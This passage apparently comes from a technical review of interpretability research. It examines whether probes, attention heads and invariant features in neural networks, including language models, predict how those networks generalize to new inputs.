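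Liang and colleagues average the input codes, so many y values are partly active at once. The resulting image looks like an overlay of memorized pictures, some with the right x and others with the right y. The network treats x and y separately, but it retrieves training images that match one or the other. To draw a single spot, it would have to find the place that matches both.

Liang and colleagues then measured how well each layer kept the coordinates apart. Let gₓₓ be the squared size of the change in a layer's activations for a small step in x, let g_yy be the same for y, and let gₓy measure how far the two changes point in the same direction. Their score is

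1 − |gₓy| / (gₓₓ + g_yy).

The score is 1 when the two changes are at right angles (gₓy = 0) and ½, its lowest possible value, when they are identical and all three numbers are equal. The score and the accuracy of linear probes for x and y both fell from layer to layer. The layers also stretched and squeezed the space of positions, especially in the withheld region. Probing only the input would have shown two perfect features and none of these changes.

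Two changes restored generalization without making the input more disentangled. For one, Liang and colleagues changed the architecture so that each value of x and each value of y had its own N × N grid of weights, laid out like the output image. They added penalties that favoured grids with a simple structure, and the grids developed stripes. The grid for x = 14, for example, might be bright along column 14 and dark elsewhere.

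Stripes reduce the task to simple arithmetic. Suppose the pixels on a stripe have value 1 and all others have value 0. If the network adds the stripe for column 14 to the stripe for row 14, the pixel where they cross has value 2, the other pixels on the stripes have value 1, and the rest have value 0. Subtracting 1 from every pixel and setting negative results to 0 leaves a single bright pixel at the crossing. This works for any column and row, whether or not training included the pair.

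Without the two penalties, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on withheld ones. Adding only the penalty that pushed each grid to use a few patterns slightly reduced the error on withheld positions. Adding only the penalty that discouraged patterns that single out individual pixels reduced it much more, but raised the error on familiar positions. Using both penalties gave the best results on withheld positions and kept the error on familiar positions low.

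Liang and colleagues also changed the training data by adding images of single vertical and horizontal stripes, in which only one coordinate had a meaningful value. Networks trained on stripes alone drew a cross in the withheld region, centred in the right place. When the training set also included some spots from outside that region, the networks learned to draw just the spot. The amount of data needed for 90 per cent accuracy grew roughly with the cube of the image's width for training on spots alone, but only in proportion to the width when stripes were included.

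Some of the benefit may arise because stripes light up pixels in the withheld region, which training on spots leaves almost entirely dark. This cannot explain why the penalized architecture succeeded, since its training data had no stripes. The study uses only one very simple task, and Liang and colleagues don't claim that either remedy would work everywhere.

### Information that one readout cannot use

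In *Beyond Task Success* (October 2026), Meng, Austin and Achim ran a controlled test of a related question, whether a representation learned for one task helps with later ones. They discarded the original readout, froze the encoder and fitted a new readout. In one experiment they also rewrote the activations using reversible changes of coordinates, which lose no information.

When every input received the same change, the score on new tasks was 0.4099, against 0.4096 with no change. When different inputs received different changes, the score fell:

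| Coordinate changes in use | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4096 |
| One, shared by all inputs | 0.4099 |
| Two | 0.3449 |
| Four | 0.2679 |
| Eight | 0.1836 |
| A different one for each input | 0.0154 |

Undoing each input's change brought the score back to 0.4096. This can happen if, for example, an encoder stores a number unchanged for half of the inputs and with its sign reversed for the other half. A readout can then recover the number exactly only if it is given which half the input belongs to, because a stored 2 could mean 2 or −2.

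Meng and colleagues also show that networks with nearly equal performance on the original task can perform very differently on new ones. In nine pairs of image classifiers, accuracy on the original task differed by 0.0036 on average, but scores on new tasks with few training examples differed by 0.1718. An extra training objective had taught the better encoder in each pair to preserve distinctions that the new tasks required. In another experiment, where the tasks required different distinctions, encoders trained with such an objective did slightly worse than those trained without one.

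This is causal evidence that a feature may be recoverable without being usable. But Meng and colleagues fit a new readout every time, so their experiments do not test whether an original, complete network keeps following its rule on new inputs.

### Correct answers without the expected features

Conversely, a network can pass the withheld test without the features a researcher would look for. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis (2025), in *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning*, built two tasks to show this. In both, the input is a picture of one coloured object on a black canvas, along with an instruction. The Translate task's instruction is to move the object six pixels up or left, and the Rotate task's is to turn it by 90 or 180 degrees.

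Shape, colour and instruction each have two values, giving eight combinations. In the Translate task, training covers red squares moving up and the three combinations that differ from this in one respect: blue squares moving up, red crosses moving up and red squares moving left. The hardest test is a blue cross moving left, which differs from every training combination in at least two respects. The theorem of Uselis and colleagues permits this as one of its training designs, but here the network must apply a rule, not just name the parts of the input. An answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

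One network got every test image right in the Translate task, including the blue crosses moving left. Dimitriadis and Samothrakis had restricted its last layer to copying whole rows and columns of pixels, which suits horizontal and vertical moves. A similar network without this restriction got about 80 per cent right. A transformer got about 40 per cent of the moderately new combinations right and none of the hardest. A convolutional network often drew the right object but moved it in the direction paired with that object in training. In the Rotate task, no network generalized meaningfully.

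Because the last layer of the successful network copies pixels, one can read off which input pixel each output pixel came from. A network that had separated the object from its background would move the object's pixels and leave the canvas alone. The successful network moved the object's pixels correctly, but it also moved black canvas pixels, about half as far as a random shuffle would have. This movement is invisible in the output because moving one black pixel onto another changes nothing.

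Dimitriadis and Samothrakis conclude that accuracy on withheld combinations does not show that a network has learned reusable parts. Their case is good, but it depends on which rule one has in mind. In the single-object pictures that the researchers tested, shifting rows and columns is a correct way to move the object, so the network follows the rule for every combination. It would break the rule on a slightly larger domain that included pictures with two objects. If the second object occupied the same columns and had to stay where it was, the network could not move the first one left without moving both.

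They also tested a model designed to represent objects separately, which got almost none of the new combinations right. That result is harder to interpret because the model had not fully learned the task, reaching only 74 per cent on familiar combinations.

### Counting or nesting

Most of these studies ask whether a network generalizes at all. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, ask which rule it follows when two rules fit all of its training data. This is Goodman's problem in a form that one can test. They trained transformers to sort strings of parentheses into "true" and "false". Two rules give the right answer on every training string:

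- **Counting:** the string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- **Nesting:** the string is true if, in addition, no point in the string has more closing than opening parentheses before it or at it.

The running depth is the number of opening parentheses so far minus the number of closing ones. Counting requires only that the depth end at 0, while nesting also requires that it never fall below 0.

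| String | Running depth | Counting | Nesting | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true | training |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | false | false | training |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false | test only |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | true | false | test only |

Li and colleagues trained 270 of these classifiers, varying the number of layers from one to three, the number of attention heads per layer, the order of the data, the random starting weights and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training. Every model got at least 99 per cent of familiar strings right. The researchers scored the models on the new strings by the nesting rule, so a model that counts gets 0 per cent and one that nests gets 100.

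The models' behaviour on new strings varied widely. Sixty-six followed the counting rule on every new string, and nearly all of these had one layer. Only 28 agreed with the nesting rule on at least 90 per cent of new strings, and three on all of them. The models form clusters, which partly fits Li and colleagues' description of rule-following as distinct categories, but many two- and three-layer models fell in between. Models that settled on nesting often did so long after they had mastered the familiar strings.

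Eighteen one-layer models instead answered "true" to a new string if it began with an opening parenthesis and "false" otherwise. This shortcut would be right only about 75 per cent of the time on familiar strings, so the models must have used a better method for those. No test on familiar strings would have distinguished them from the other models. They are a naturally occurring case of the gate in the matching-token network. Li and colleagues suggest that the shortcut is left over from early training and that the models learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. All 18 were trained without weight decay, which would tend to remove such leftovers.

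### Forecasting the rule from attention

An attention head is a part of a transformer that gathers information from other positions in the input, weighting each one. These classifiers produce their answer at a marker after the last parenthesis, so Li and colleagues looked at the weights each head gives the parentheses from that marker. A position is a violation if the running depth there is below 0. In `())(`, the third position is the only violation.

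They call a head hierarchical if its weights separate violations from other positions on at least 80 per cent of the strings that contain both. Such a head tracks an abstract property of the string, regardless of the string's length and exact sequence. The two main types are violation-detecting heads, which always give more weight to violations, and sign-matching heads, which give more weight to violations if the last parenthesis is one and to the other positions if it isn't. On `())(`, a violation-detecting head gives more weight to the third position, and a sign-matching head to the first, second and fourth.

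Li and colleagues identified these heads using only familiar strings, then used them to predict how the models would behave on new ones. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head gave the same answer as the nesting rule on more than half of the new strings. About a third of the models that met this threshold had no hierarchical head, so the prediction missed them. This is possible because a transformer can check nesting even when its attention is spread evenly.

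How impressive the 96 per cent is depends on how common nesting was in these models anyway. A better measure is the probability that a forecast ranks a randomly chosen nesting model above a randomly chosen other model, where 0.5 is chance. Li and colleagues calculated this for models that they had not used to fit the forecast:

| Basis of the forecast | Training settings already covered | New training settings |
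|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For models trained with familiar settings, the settings gave a better forecast than internal evidence did. When the combination of depth and weight decay was new, internal evidence clearly beat the settings, though it was less reliable than it had been for familiar settings. General statistics, such as the largest weight and the average position of attention, did slightly better than the head that Li and colleagues had explained.

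They repeated the study with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. To turn "My dog does like the birds that do sing" into a question, a model has to move "does" to the front. It could do this by moving the first auxiliary verb or the auxiliary of the main clause. These are the same word in every training sentence, but they differ in "My dog who doesn't bark does sleep". The main-clause rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't bark sleep?", and the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my dog who bark does sleep?" All 79 models had the same design and essentially differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data.

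Li and colleagues looked in 79 models for heads in the first three layers that give substantial weight to the main-clause auxiliary. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76 per cent favoured the main-clause rule on new sentences. These made up 85 per cent of all the models that favoured the rule, so about 53 of the 79 did. Finding the head therefore raised the probability that a model favoured the rule from 67 to 76 per cent, and not finding it lowered the probability to about 40 per cent. The head is evidence that a model favours the rule, but much weaker evidence than the 76 per cent alone might suggest.

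The evidence also doesn't justify this head's name. In training sentences, the main-clause auxiliary is always the first one, so a head that tracks the first auxiliary would pass the same test. The forecast worked to some extent because the head was more common in models that generalized one way, although no one had established what the head tracks.

### What happened when the heads were removed

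If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make models follow it less. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced the attention weights in every head with equal weights, so that no head favored any position. On new strings, models with violation-detecting heads then followed the rule less, but models with sign-matching heads followed it more, even though both types of head had predicted about equally well that a model would follow the rule. Disabling one head at a time had similar but smaller effects.

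For this comparison, Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behaviour on new strings. When they instead classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the forecast, disabling either type tended to reduce nesting.

The two classifications differ because some heads behave differently on new strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on new ones. All new strings end at depth 0, so a sign-matching head should have favoured positions without violations. A description of these heads that was accurate for familiar strings would therefore have been wrong for new ones, however many familiar strings it was based on. None of the violation-detecting heads became sign-matching on new strings.

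Li and colleagues offer two explanations for heads that occur alongside a rule but work against it. The heads may be a side effect of learning to nest, or they may help on familiar strings but malfunction on new ones. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct. Weight decay made sign-matching heads more common, so they are probably not leftovers from early training.

Tests on familiar strings were also a poor guide to what the heads do on new ones. Equalizing all attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but had large effects on new strings. Across models, the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that the models contain backup mechanisms that work well enough on familiar strings but fail on new ones.

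In the question-forming models, disabling the heads had almost no effect on either familiar or new sentences. So a head that predicts a rule may help the model apply it, hinder this or make no measurable difference. Li and colleagues present the parentheses result as proof that a feature's predictive value can differ from its causal role, not as a general pattern.

### A population of models and a single model

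Li and colleagues show that researchers can use a model's internal structure to predict how it will generalize, even if they are wrong about what that structure does. The prediction is trustworthy because it draws on a population of comparable models whose behaviour on the new inputs is known, which provides the frequencies needed to apply Bayes' theorem.

Someone who audits a single model has no such population of models. The auditor could find a hierarchical head and guess that the model applies the nesting rule, but would not know whether such guesses are right 96 per cent of the time or 60. Experiments on that one model would not reveal this rate, because the effect of disabling the head on familiar inputs is a poor guide to its effect on new ones, and the head may behave differently when the inputs change.

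The auditor might train many smaller models on a similar task and use them as the population. But forecasts on the parentheses task became noticeably worse when only depth and weight decay were new, and a large language model would differ from the smaller models in far more ways. Li and colleagues add that individual heads and random variation matter less in larger models, which may make the same analysis harder. Their tasks also have known rules and a known set of inputs on which those rules disagree.

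Anyone with such a set of inputs can usually run the model on them and read the answers. A prediction from internal features is most useful when that is not possible, for instance because the test would be dangerous or the relevant situation has not yet arisen. The prediction must then be based on other models whose outcomes are already known.

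## Probes that look for the same rule across different content in language models

Researchers who study a large language model usually can't withhold part of a task from its training, because a company has already trained it on an enormous body of text. Instead, they fit a probe on some topics, vocabularies or languages and test it on others. If the probe still works, the feature it reads is at least partly independent of the content. But the model may have trained on plenty of the test content, so a successful transfer is weak evidence about content that is new to the model.

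### Fitting on one vocabulary and testing on another

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used a clean version of this design:

1. They chose six patterns of repetition among four words: AABA, AABB, ABAA, ABAB, ABBA and ABBB.
2. They wrote each pattern in two vocabularies with no words in common. ABBA might be "cat dog dog cat" in one and "oil pig pig oil" in the other.
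3. They gave the model two complete examples of a pattern, followed by the first three words of another example, and recorded the activations at the last word.
4. They fitted a linear probe to name the pattern in one vocabulary, tested it on the other, then swapped the vocabularies and averaged the two accuracies.
5. For comparison, they fitted a probe to surface content, in this case the identity of the last word.

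In Qwen3-8B, the pattern probe transferred best in the middle layers, and the word probe did worse in roughly the same layers. Four other models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families showed the same broad trend. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the middle layers turn information about particular words into a representation of the rule.

This result is weaker than it looks because the first three words of the unfinished example narrow the six possible patterns to two. If they are "oil oil pig", for instance, the pattern must be AABA or AABB. A probe that reads only the repetition among those three words will be right half the time, compared with about 17 per cent for random guessing among all six patterns. Only accuracy above 50 per cent is therefore evidence that the activations represent the whole pattern.

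Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, which later layers read. Each probe reads only what one layer adds. If the word probe does badly on a middle layer, this shows that the layer adds little information about the word, not that the model has discarded it. The model still needs the words to complete the pattern.

### What shuffled labels rule out

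The pattern probe had 120 sequences per vocabulary, far fewer than the number of activations in a layer. With so few examples, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so its accuracy on the examples used to fit it is not evidence that the layer encodes the pattern.

Researchers often compare a probe with a shuffled-label baseline, which is the same kind of probe trained on randomly assigned labels and tested on correctly labelled examples. If the baseline does as well as the real probe, the score comes from the procedure, not the property. A control task, which Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019, instead gives each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on this task only by memorizing words, so a high score means it could also be memorizing them on the real task.

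Neither check rules out a correlate, meaning another property that goes along with the one of interest. Suppose the ungrammatical sentences in a dataset are also longer. A probe that measures length will do well with the true labels and no better than chance with shuffled ones, just like a probe that detects grammatical errors, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to both length and grammar. To exclude length, a researcher has to vary it independently of grammar.

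### Grammatical errors of many kinds

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested several possible correlates in 25 models, with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. It takes the average activations for grammatical sentences, μ₁, and for ungrammatical ones, μ₀, and uses the difference,

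θ = μ₁ − μ₀.

After centring the activations on zero, it classifies a sentence with activations x as grammatical if θ·x is positive.

They fitted this probe on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook. They then tested it on BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of sentences, each containing one kind of error, such as "These dogs likes to jump". A probe counted as successful on a set if it significantly outperformed a shuffled-label probe, by at least five percentage points. The success rate ranged from 13.4 per cent in the smallest model to 94.0 per cent in Qwen3-14B.

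In a second experiment, each probe was fitted on one kind of error and tested on the others. The success rate fell by only about two percentage points on average when tests between errors in the same grammatical category were left out. The probes therefore detect something that errors in different grammatical categories have in common.

Li and Kim then tried to explain the result away:

- **Earlier differences between the sentences.** Just before the error, both versions of a sentence are still grammatical. Probes fitted at that point found nothing.
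- **Probability.** Ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable. When the researchers fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model.
- **Plausibility.** Probes fitted on plausible sentences lost only 1.1 points on average when tested on sentences that made no sense.

These controls make a strong case that the probes don't merely detect strange or unlikely sentences. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They made ungrammatical copies of 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained probes on these crude errors and tested them on the much subtler errors in BLiMP. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random grammatical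 sentence above a random ungrammatical one, where 0.5 is chance. Across six models, the probes scored 0.71 to 0.79, while the probability that the model assigned to each sentence, adjusted for length, scored 0.58 to 0.62. But the probes were worse than sentence probability at identifying the plausible sentence when both were grammatical, as with "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle".

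The feature is real, but it falls far short of a general test for grammaticality. A probe can meet Li and Kim's criterion for success by classifying 56 per cent of a balanced set correctly. Mean accuracy on English was only 66.6 per cent in their five strongest models.

Averages also hide large differences between kinds of error. In Gemma-2-9B, the largest model Wang and colleagues tested, the probe scored 0.96 on agreement between determiners and nouns (violated in "this cats") but 0.67 on ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the context supplies. Even Qwen3-14B, Li and Kim's best model on BLiMP, failed on four of the 67 sets. The average therefore doesn't show whether a probe will do well on a kind of error that hasn't been tested.

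### From English to other languages

A feature that tracks grammaticality in general should also transfer between languages, and Wang and colleagues' English probe did to some extent. In Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0.83 on Swedish, 0.67 to 0.73 on Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Chinese, and 0.65 on Russian. In the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B, its scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.68.

Wang and colleagues also fitted a probe in Llama-3.2-1B on each of the six other languages and tested it on the remaining five. These probes scored between 0.49 and 0.60, which is close to chance. They suggest that English dominates the model's representations because it dominates the training text.

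Another possible explanation is the probe's training data. The English probe was trained on randomly corrupted sentences, while most of the others were trained on benchmarks of particular errors. The exception is the Swedish probe, which was also trained on corrupted sentences but scored no higher than 0.59, so the training data are at most part of the explanation. The choice of training examples also matters within English. Probes fitted on BLiMP's subtle errors scored 0.97 or 0.98 on the corrupted sentences, but probes fitted on the corrupted sentences scored no more than 0.79 on BLiMP, even though the models were the same. When a probe fails to transfer, the model may still have a shared feature that the probe's training examples did not isolate.

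Li and Kim found that how well grammaticality probes transfer across languages depends on the model. They fitted probes on English and tested them on French, German, Hebrew, Russian and Mandarin. These probes did almost as well as probes fitted on the test language in two Llama models, but much worse in Qwen3-4B and OLMo-7B. A grammaticality feature may therefore be shared across languages much more in one model than in another of similar size.

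### Deeper trees and a possible shortcut

Transfer can also go from small problems to larger ones. Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *H-Probes*, gave models a drawing of a branching tree with numbered nodes and asked for the shortest route from one node to another, sometimes followed by a second route onward. They recorded the activations for each node in the written answer and looked for two features. One is the distance between two nodes, counted in steps along the tree. The other is a node's depth, the number of steps from the root. The distance probe learns a matrix B for which

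‖Bxᵢ − Bxⱼ‖ ≈ the distance between nodes i and j,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the activations for the two nodes, reduced to ten dimensions.

The researchers fitted the probes on trees with one or two levels below the root and tested them on trees with three or four. In a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, predicted and true distances remained strongly correlated on the deeper trees. For depth, the correlation was 0.2 to 0.3, but it was at most 0.37 even on new examples of the small trees. Dawes and colleagues suggest that distance transfers better because a model can compute it locally, while depth requires keeping track of the root.

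The positions of nodes in the written answer could explain at least some of this more simply. On a shortest route through a tree, the distance between two nodes always equals the difference between their positions in the answer. For example, the second and fifth nodes are three steps apart in any tree. Half of the examples asked for a single route. On these, a probe that measured only how far apart two nodes were in the answer would recover the tree distance perfectly whenever the answer was correct, however deep the tree. This would also explain why the probes did better on correct answers than on incorrect ones.

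The shuffled-label baseline can't exclude this shortcut, for the same reason that it can't exclude sentence length. Removing the six dimensions that the two probes found reduced the model's accuracy about as much as removing the six directions in which its activations varied most. This is evidence that the dimensions matter, but not that they represent the tree. The best evidence against the shortcut comes from answers with two routes, where the model may double back and visit a node twice. In the selected examples that Dawes and colleagues show, the activations follow the shape of the tree. A stricter test would score the probe only on pairs of nodes for which the two measures differ.

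They also looked for hierarchy in worked solutions to school maths problems and in a separate benchmark of hierarchical tasks. The probes recovered depth better than distance, with best correlations of 0.49 for depth and 0.29 for distance in the reasoning model's maths solutions, and 0.91 and 0.37 on the benchmark. Because new probes were fitted for each kind of task, these results show that the method carried over, but not that a single feature did.

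### Deciding which changes preserve meaning

Words in a repetition pattern are clearly interchangeable, but for ordinary sentences a researcher has to decide which changes preserve the meaning. In *Invariant Features in Language Models*, Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026) collected 1,400 groups of sentences, each with a central sentence, 20 paraphrases and 20 sentences with a different meaning. For "What is the official language of France?", one paraphrase is "Which language holds official status in France?", and one sentence with a different meaning is "What is the national currency of France?"

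For each direction v in activation space, they compare how far the activations move along it in the two cases:

λ(v) = average squared movement when the meaning changes / average squared movement under paraphrase.

If these averages are 5 and 0.5, their ratio λ is 10. The directions with the highest ratios form the group's invariant subspace. The calculation uses only ten paraphrases per group, and the activations have thousands of dimensions, so the activations would vary little along most directions across those ten anyway. The important test therefore uses the ten held-out paraphrases.

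Dasgupta and colleagues replaced the part of a sentence's activations inside the invariant subspace with the corresponding part from another sentence. They then measured the change in the model's next-word probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (0 means no change). Across nine models, the divergence was 0.03 to 0.05 when the other sentence was a paraphrase, 0.34 to 0.43 when it had a different meaning but came from the same group, and 0.97 to 0.99 when it came from another group. The models evidently use this part of the activations, and paraphrasing barely changes it.

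Each group of paraphrases has its own subspace that paraphrasing leaves unchanged, so the result does not establish one subspace that works for all meanings. A feature that is invariant in the group-theoretic sense has to be a single function that applies to every input. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore call their structure local rather than universal. The separation is also incomplete, because swapping the part of the activations outside the subspace between paraphrases noticeably changed the output.

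Their choice of paraphrases is also open to dispute. They count changing a question to a statement as preserving meaning, which may be reasonable for identifying a sentence's subject matter. But a model that must answer questions and leave statements alone has to distinguish the two. A subspace that ignored this difference would be useless for predicting whether the model follows that rule, however stable it was under every other paraphrase.

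### Proficiency probes that failed on new corpora

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, looked for a feature that tracks how well someone writes in a foreign language. They used 6,049 learner essays from nine corpora in seven languages, graded on the Common European Framework, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. They fitted five kinds of linear and nonlinear probes to seven embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers.

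In one test, they held back a fifth of the essays from across the whole collection. In the other, they fitted the probes on eight corpora and tested them on the ninth. They also trained a simple baseline on three surface features: essay length, average sentence length and average word length. The scores below measure agreement with the human grades, where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect, and large errors count for more than small ones.

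| | New essays from familiar corpora | Essays from a missing corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, on average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Surface features | 0.446 | 0.336 |
| Advantage of the probes | 0.141 | 0.043 |

On a corpus left out of training, the probes did barely better than counting words and letters. The first test covered seven languages and many essay topics, so its result could easily have been mistaken for evidence of a general feature. But every corpus in that test had also contributed essays to the training data, so the test did not reveal how poorly the probes did on a new corpus.

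Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan think that the probes relied on properties of each corpus, such as its language and topics. They did not test this explanation separately, but their data make it plausible. In the Italian corpus, 804 of 806 essays were graded below B2, while in one of the two English corpora, 487 of 488 were graded B1 or higher. A probe that detected the language or the essay question could therefore predict the grade fairly well without measuring the quality of the writing.

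Differences in grading could also have contributed to the weaker results. Grades in one corpus came from the course a student attended, and in another from judges who compared pairs of essays. If B1 means something different in each, even a perfect probe would agree less with the grades. The choice of probe is a less likely cause, since all five kinds did worse on corpora left out of training. But all five were trained on the same essays, so the failure does not prove that the models lack a general proficiency feature.

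It is also unclear how much of the variation between corpora is unrelated to proficiency. More advanced learners often write on harder topics, and writing well may include being able to write in different genres. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan doubt that proficiency can be fully separated from topic and genre. If it can't, there may be no proficiency feature that stays the same across content.

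### How much variation the tests cover

The formal definition of invariance requires m(g·x) = m(x) for every transformation g and every input x. Each of these studies samples a small part of that range, and they differ in whether they also checked the model's behaviour:

| Study | Variation in the tests | Was the model's behaviour correct on the same inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Two vocabularies in one fixed format | Accuracy reported for maths problems, not for the pattern sequences |
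| Li and Kim | Many kinds of error, six languages | Yes, on BLiMP: did the model give the grammatical sentence a higher probability? |
| Wang and colleagues | Many kinds of error, seven languages | Yes: sentence probabilities and direct questions about grammaticality |
| Dawes and colleagues | Trees with one to four levels below the root | Yes: was the route right? |
| Dasgupta and colleagues | 20 paraphrases of each of 1,400 sentences | No: they measured how far the output shifted |
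| Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan | Nine corpora, seven languages | No: embedding models give no answer to mark |

The change of vocabulary in the repetition patterns comes closest to a group action, since it replaces words one for one and can be reversed. But it is only one of a vast number of possible replacements, and both vocabularies appeared in the same layout. A feature that depends on that layout, such as one that compares the first and fourth words of the whole sequence, might transfer perfectly between vocabularies but fail if the prompt began with an extra word.

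Transfer accuracy is also an indirect measure of invariance. A probe that is right on 80 per cent of sequences in each vocabulary could still give different answers for as many as 40 per cent of the matched pairs, if its errors in the two vocabularies fall on different pairs. An invariant feature would give the same answer for both sequences in every pair. Researchers could measure invariance directly by comparing the probe's output on each sequence with its output on the counterpart in the other vocabulary.

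Even a completely invariant feature may not control the model's answers, as in the matching-token network. The grammaticality studies found a smaller gap between feature and behaviour in real models. Wang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B on pairs of sentences from BLiMP. The probe identified the grammatical sentence 88 per cent of the time, but the model gave it the higher probability only 75 per cent of the time. The activations evidently contain information about grammar that the model does not fully use when it assigns probabilities.

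For ellipsis, by contrast, sentence probability identified the grammatical sentence more often than the probe did in all six models (82 to 89 per cent of pairs, compared with 71 to 78 per cent). An auditor who used only the probe would have underestimated how well the models handle ellipsis and overestimated how well they handle many other constructions.

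## Whether changing an invariant feature changes what a language model does

Interventions can test whether a model's answers depend on the feature that a probe detects. The probe's transfer between vocabularies or languages does not show this. If the model uses an invariant feature to apply a rule, the same change to that feature should have the same effect in every format.

### Swapping one feature between two inputs

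Patching a whole set of activations transfers everything they encode, so it can't isolate the effect of one feature. An interchange intervention transfers only the part that lies in a chosen subspace. The researcher runs the model on a base input and a source input. Let r_base and r_src be the activations at the same place in the two runs, and let the rows of Q be perpendicular directions of length one that span the subspace. The base run then continues with

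r_new = (I − QᵀQ)r_base + QᵀQr_src,

where I is the identity matrix. The first term is the base activations without the feature, and the second is the feature as it was in the source run.

For example, suppose there are only two activations and the feature is the single direction Q = (0.6, 0.8). If r_base = (5, 0) and r_src = (0, 10), the feature has the value 3 in the base run and 8 in the source run. The formula gives r_new = (8, 4), where the feature has the value 8, as in the source run. The value along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6) is 4, as in the base run.

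Steering adds the same vector αv on every input, often at a strength that no real input would produce. An interchange intervention sets the feature to a value it has on some real input, so its results are better evidence of how the model normally works.

Researchers rarely know Q in advance, so distributed alignment search learns it from pairs of inputs. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the model might be using, such as "work out which name occurs only once, then output it". The algorithm determines the right answer after each swap, and training adjusts Q until the model's answers match the algorithm's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new swaps on which the two answers match.

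### Causal heads and invariant heads

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) tested whether the parts of a model that represent a concept in the same way across formats also produce the model's answers. Their prompts gave a few examples of a concept and then a word for the model to respond to. The seven concepts were antonyms, synonyms, categories, causes and effects, translation, past tenses, and plurals. Each appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 with 7 and 72 billion.

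The researchers ranked every attention head twice, once by its causal effect. For that ranking, they damaged the prompts by pairing the example words with unrelated answers, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts and recorded how much the probability of the right answer, "dirty", rose.

A head's invariance score is the rank correlation, across every pair of the 1,050 prompts, between how similar the head's two outputs are and whether the two prompts share a concept. A head scores well if its output for an open-ended antonym prompt is more like its output for a multiple-choice antonym prompt than like its output for an open-ended plural prompt.

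In all four models, none of the five heads with the largest causal effects was among the five most invariant. Lists this short would rarely overlap even if the two properties were unrelated, since the smaller Llama model alone has 1,024 heads. The result therefore shows that invariance is a poor guide to causal importance, but not that a head can't have both properties. In the smaller Llama model, 28 heads were in the top 100 for both, compared with about ten expected by chance. But only a few heads in each model had a measurable causal effect, so most of those 28 probably contributed little.

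Opiełka and colleagues call the summed output of the top causal heads a function vector, and the summed output of the top invariant heads a concept vector. In the larger Llama model, function vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors clustered by concept, though they retained some information about the prompt format.

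Opiełka and colleagues chose the causal heads by patching from intact English prompts into damaged English prompts, which might favour heads that work only in English. To address this concern, they patched between formats in the larger Llama model, in all six combinations. In each combination, between one and four of the original top five causal heads ranked in the top five again, and none of the top five invariant heads did. This answers the concern for four of the combinations. In the other two, which patched into multiple-choice prompts, no head raised the probability of the right answer by more than 0.02, so the rankings are less informative.

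### What the invariant heads can do

The same study shows that concept vectors can affect a model's answers. Opiełka and colleagues wrote ambiguous prompts that first gave three examples of one concept, such as antonyms, and then two examples of translation from English to French. Without intervention, the models tended to continue translating. The researchers tried to restore the first concept by adding a function vector or a concept vector to the activations at the last token.

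One prompt ended with "salty". Without steering, the larger Llama model gave "sweet" a probability of only 2 per cent. The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most after steering, in percentage points:

| Format that supplied the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" and "dou", the beginnings of French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 | "sweet", +54 |
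| English, multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

Function vectors carried both the format and the concept. Concept vectors carried much less of the format, and across all four models their effects on the next word varied less with the format they came from. When the prompts being steered were in Spanish, concept vectors from English prompts made the Spanish antonym more likely, so they evidently encode more than "English antonym". But they usually had a smaller effect than function vectors when the formats matched. They also had almost no effect on prompts without examples, where steering has to introduce the task instead of strengthening one already present.

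Opiełka and colleagues used antonym prompts to search for a steering strength, then multiplied the vectors by 10 in three models and by 15 in the fourth. The experiment shows that the later layers can respond to the invariant feature when it is amplified this much, but it does not show that they respond to it at its normal size.

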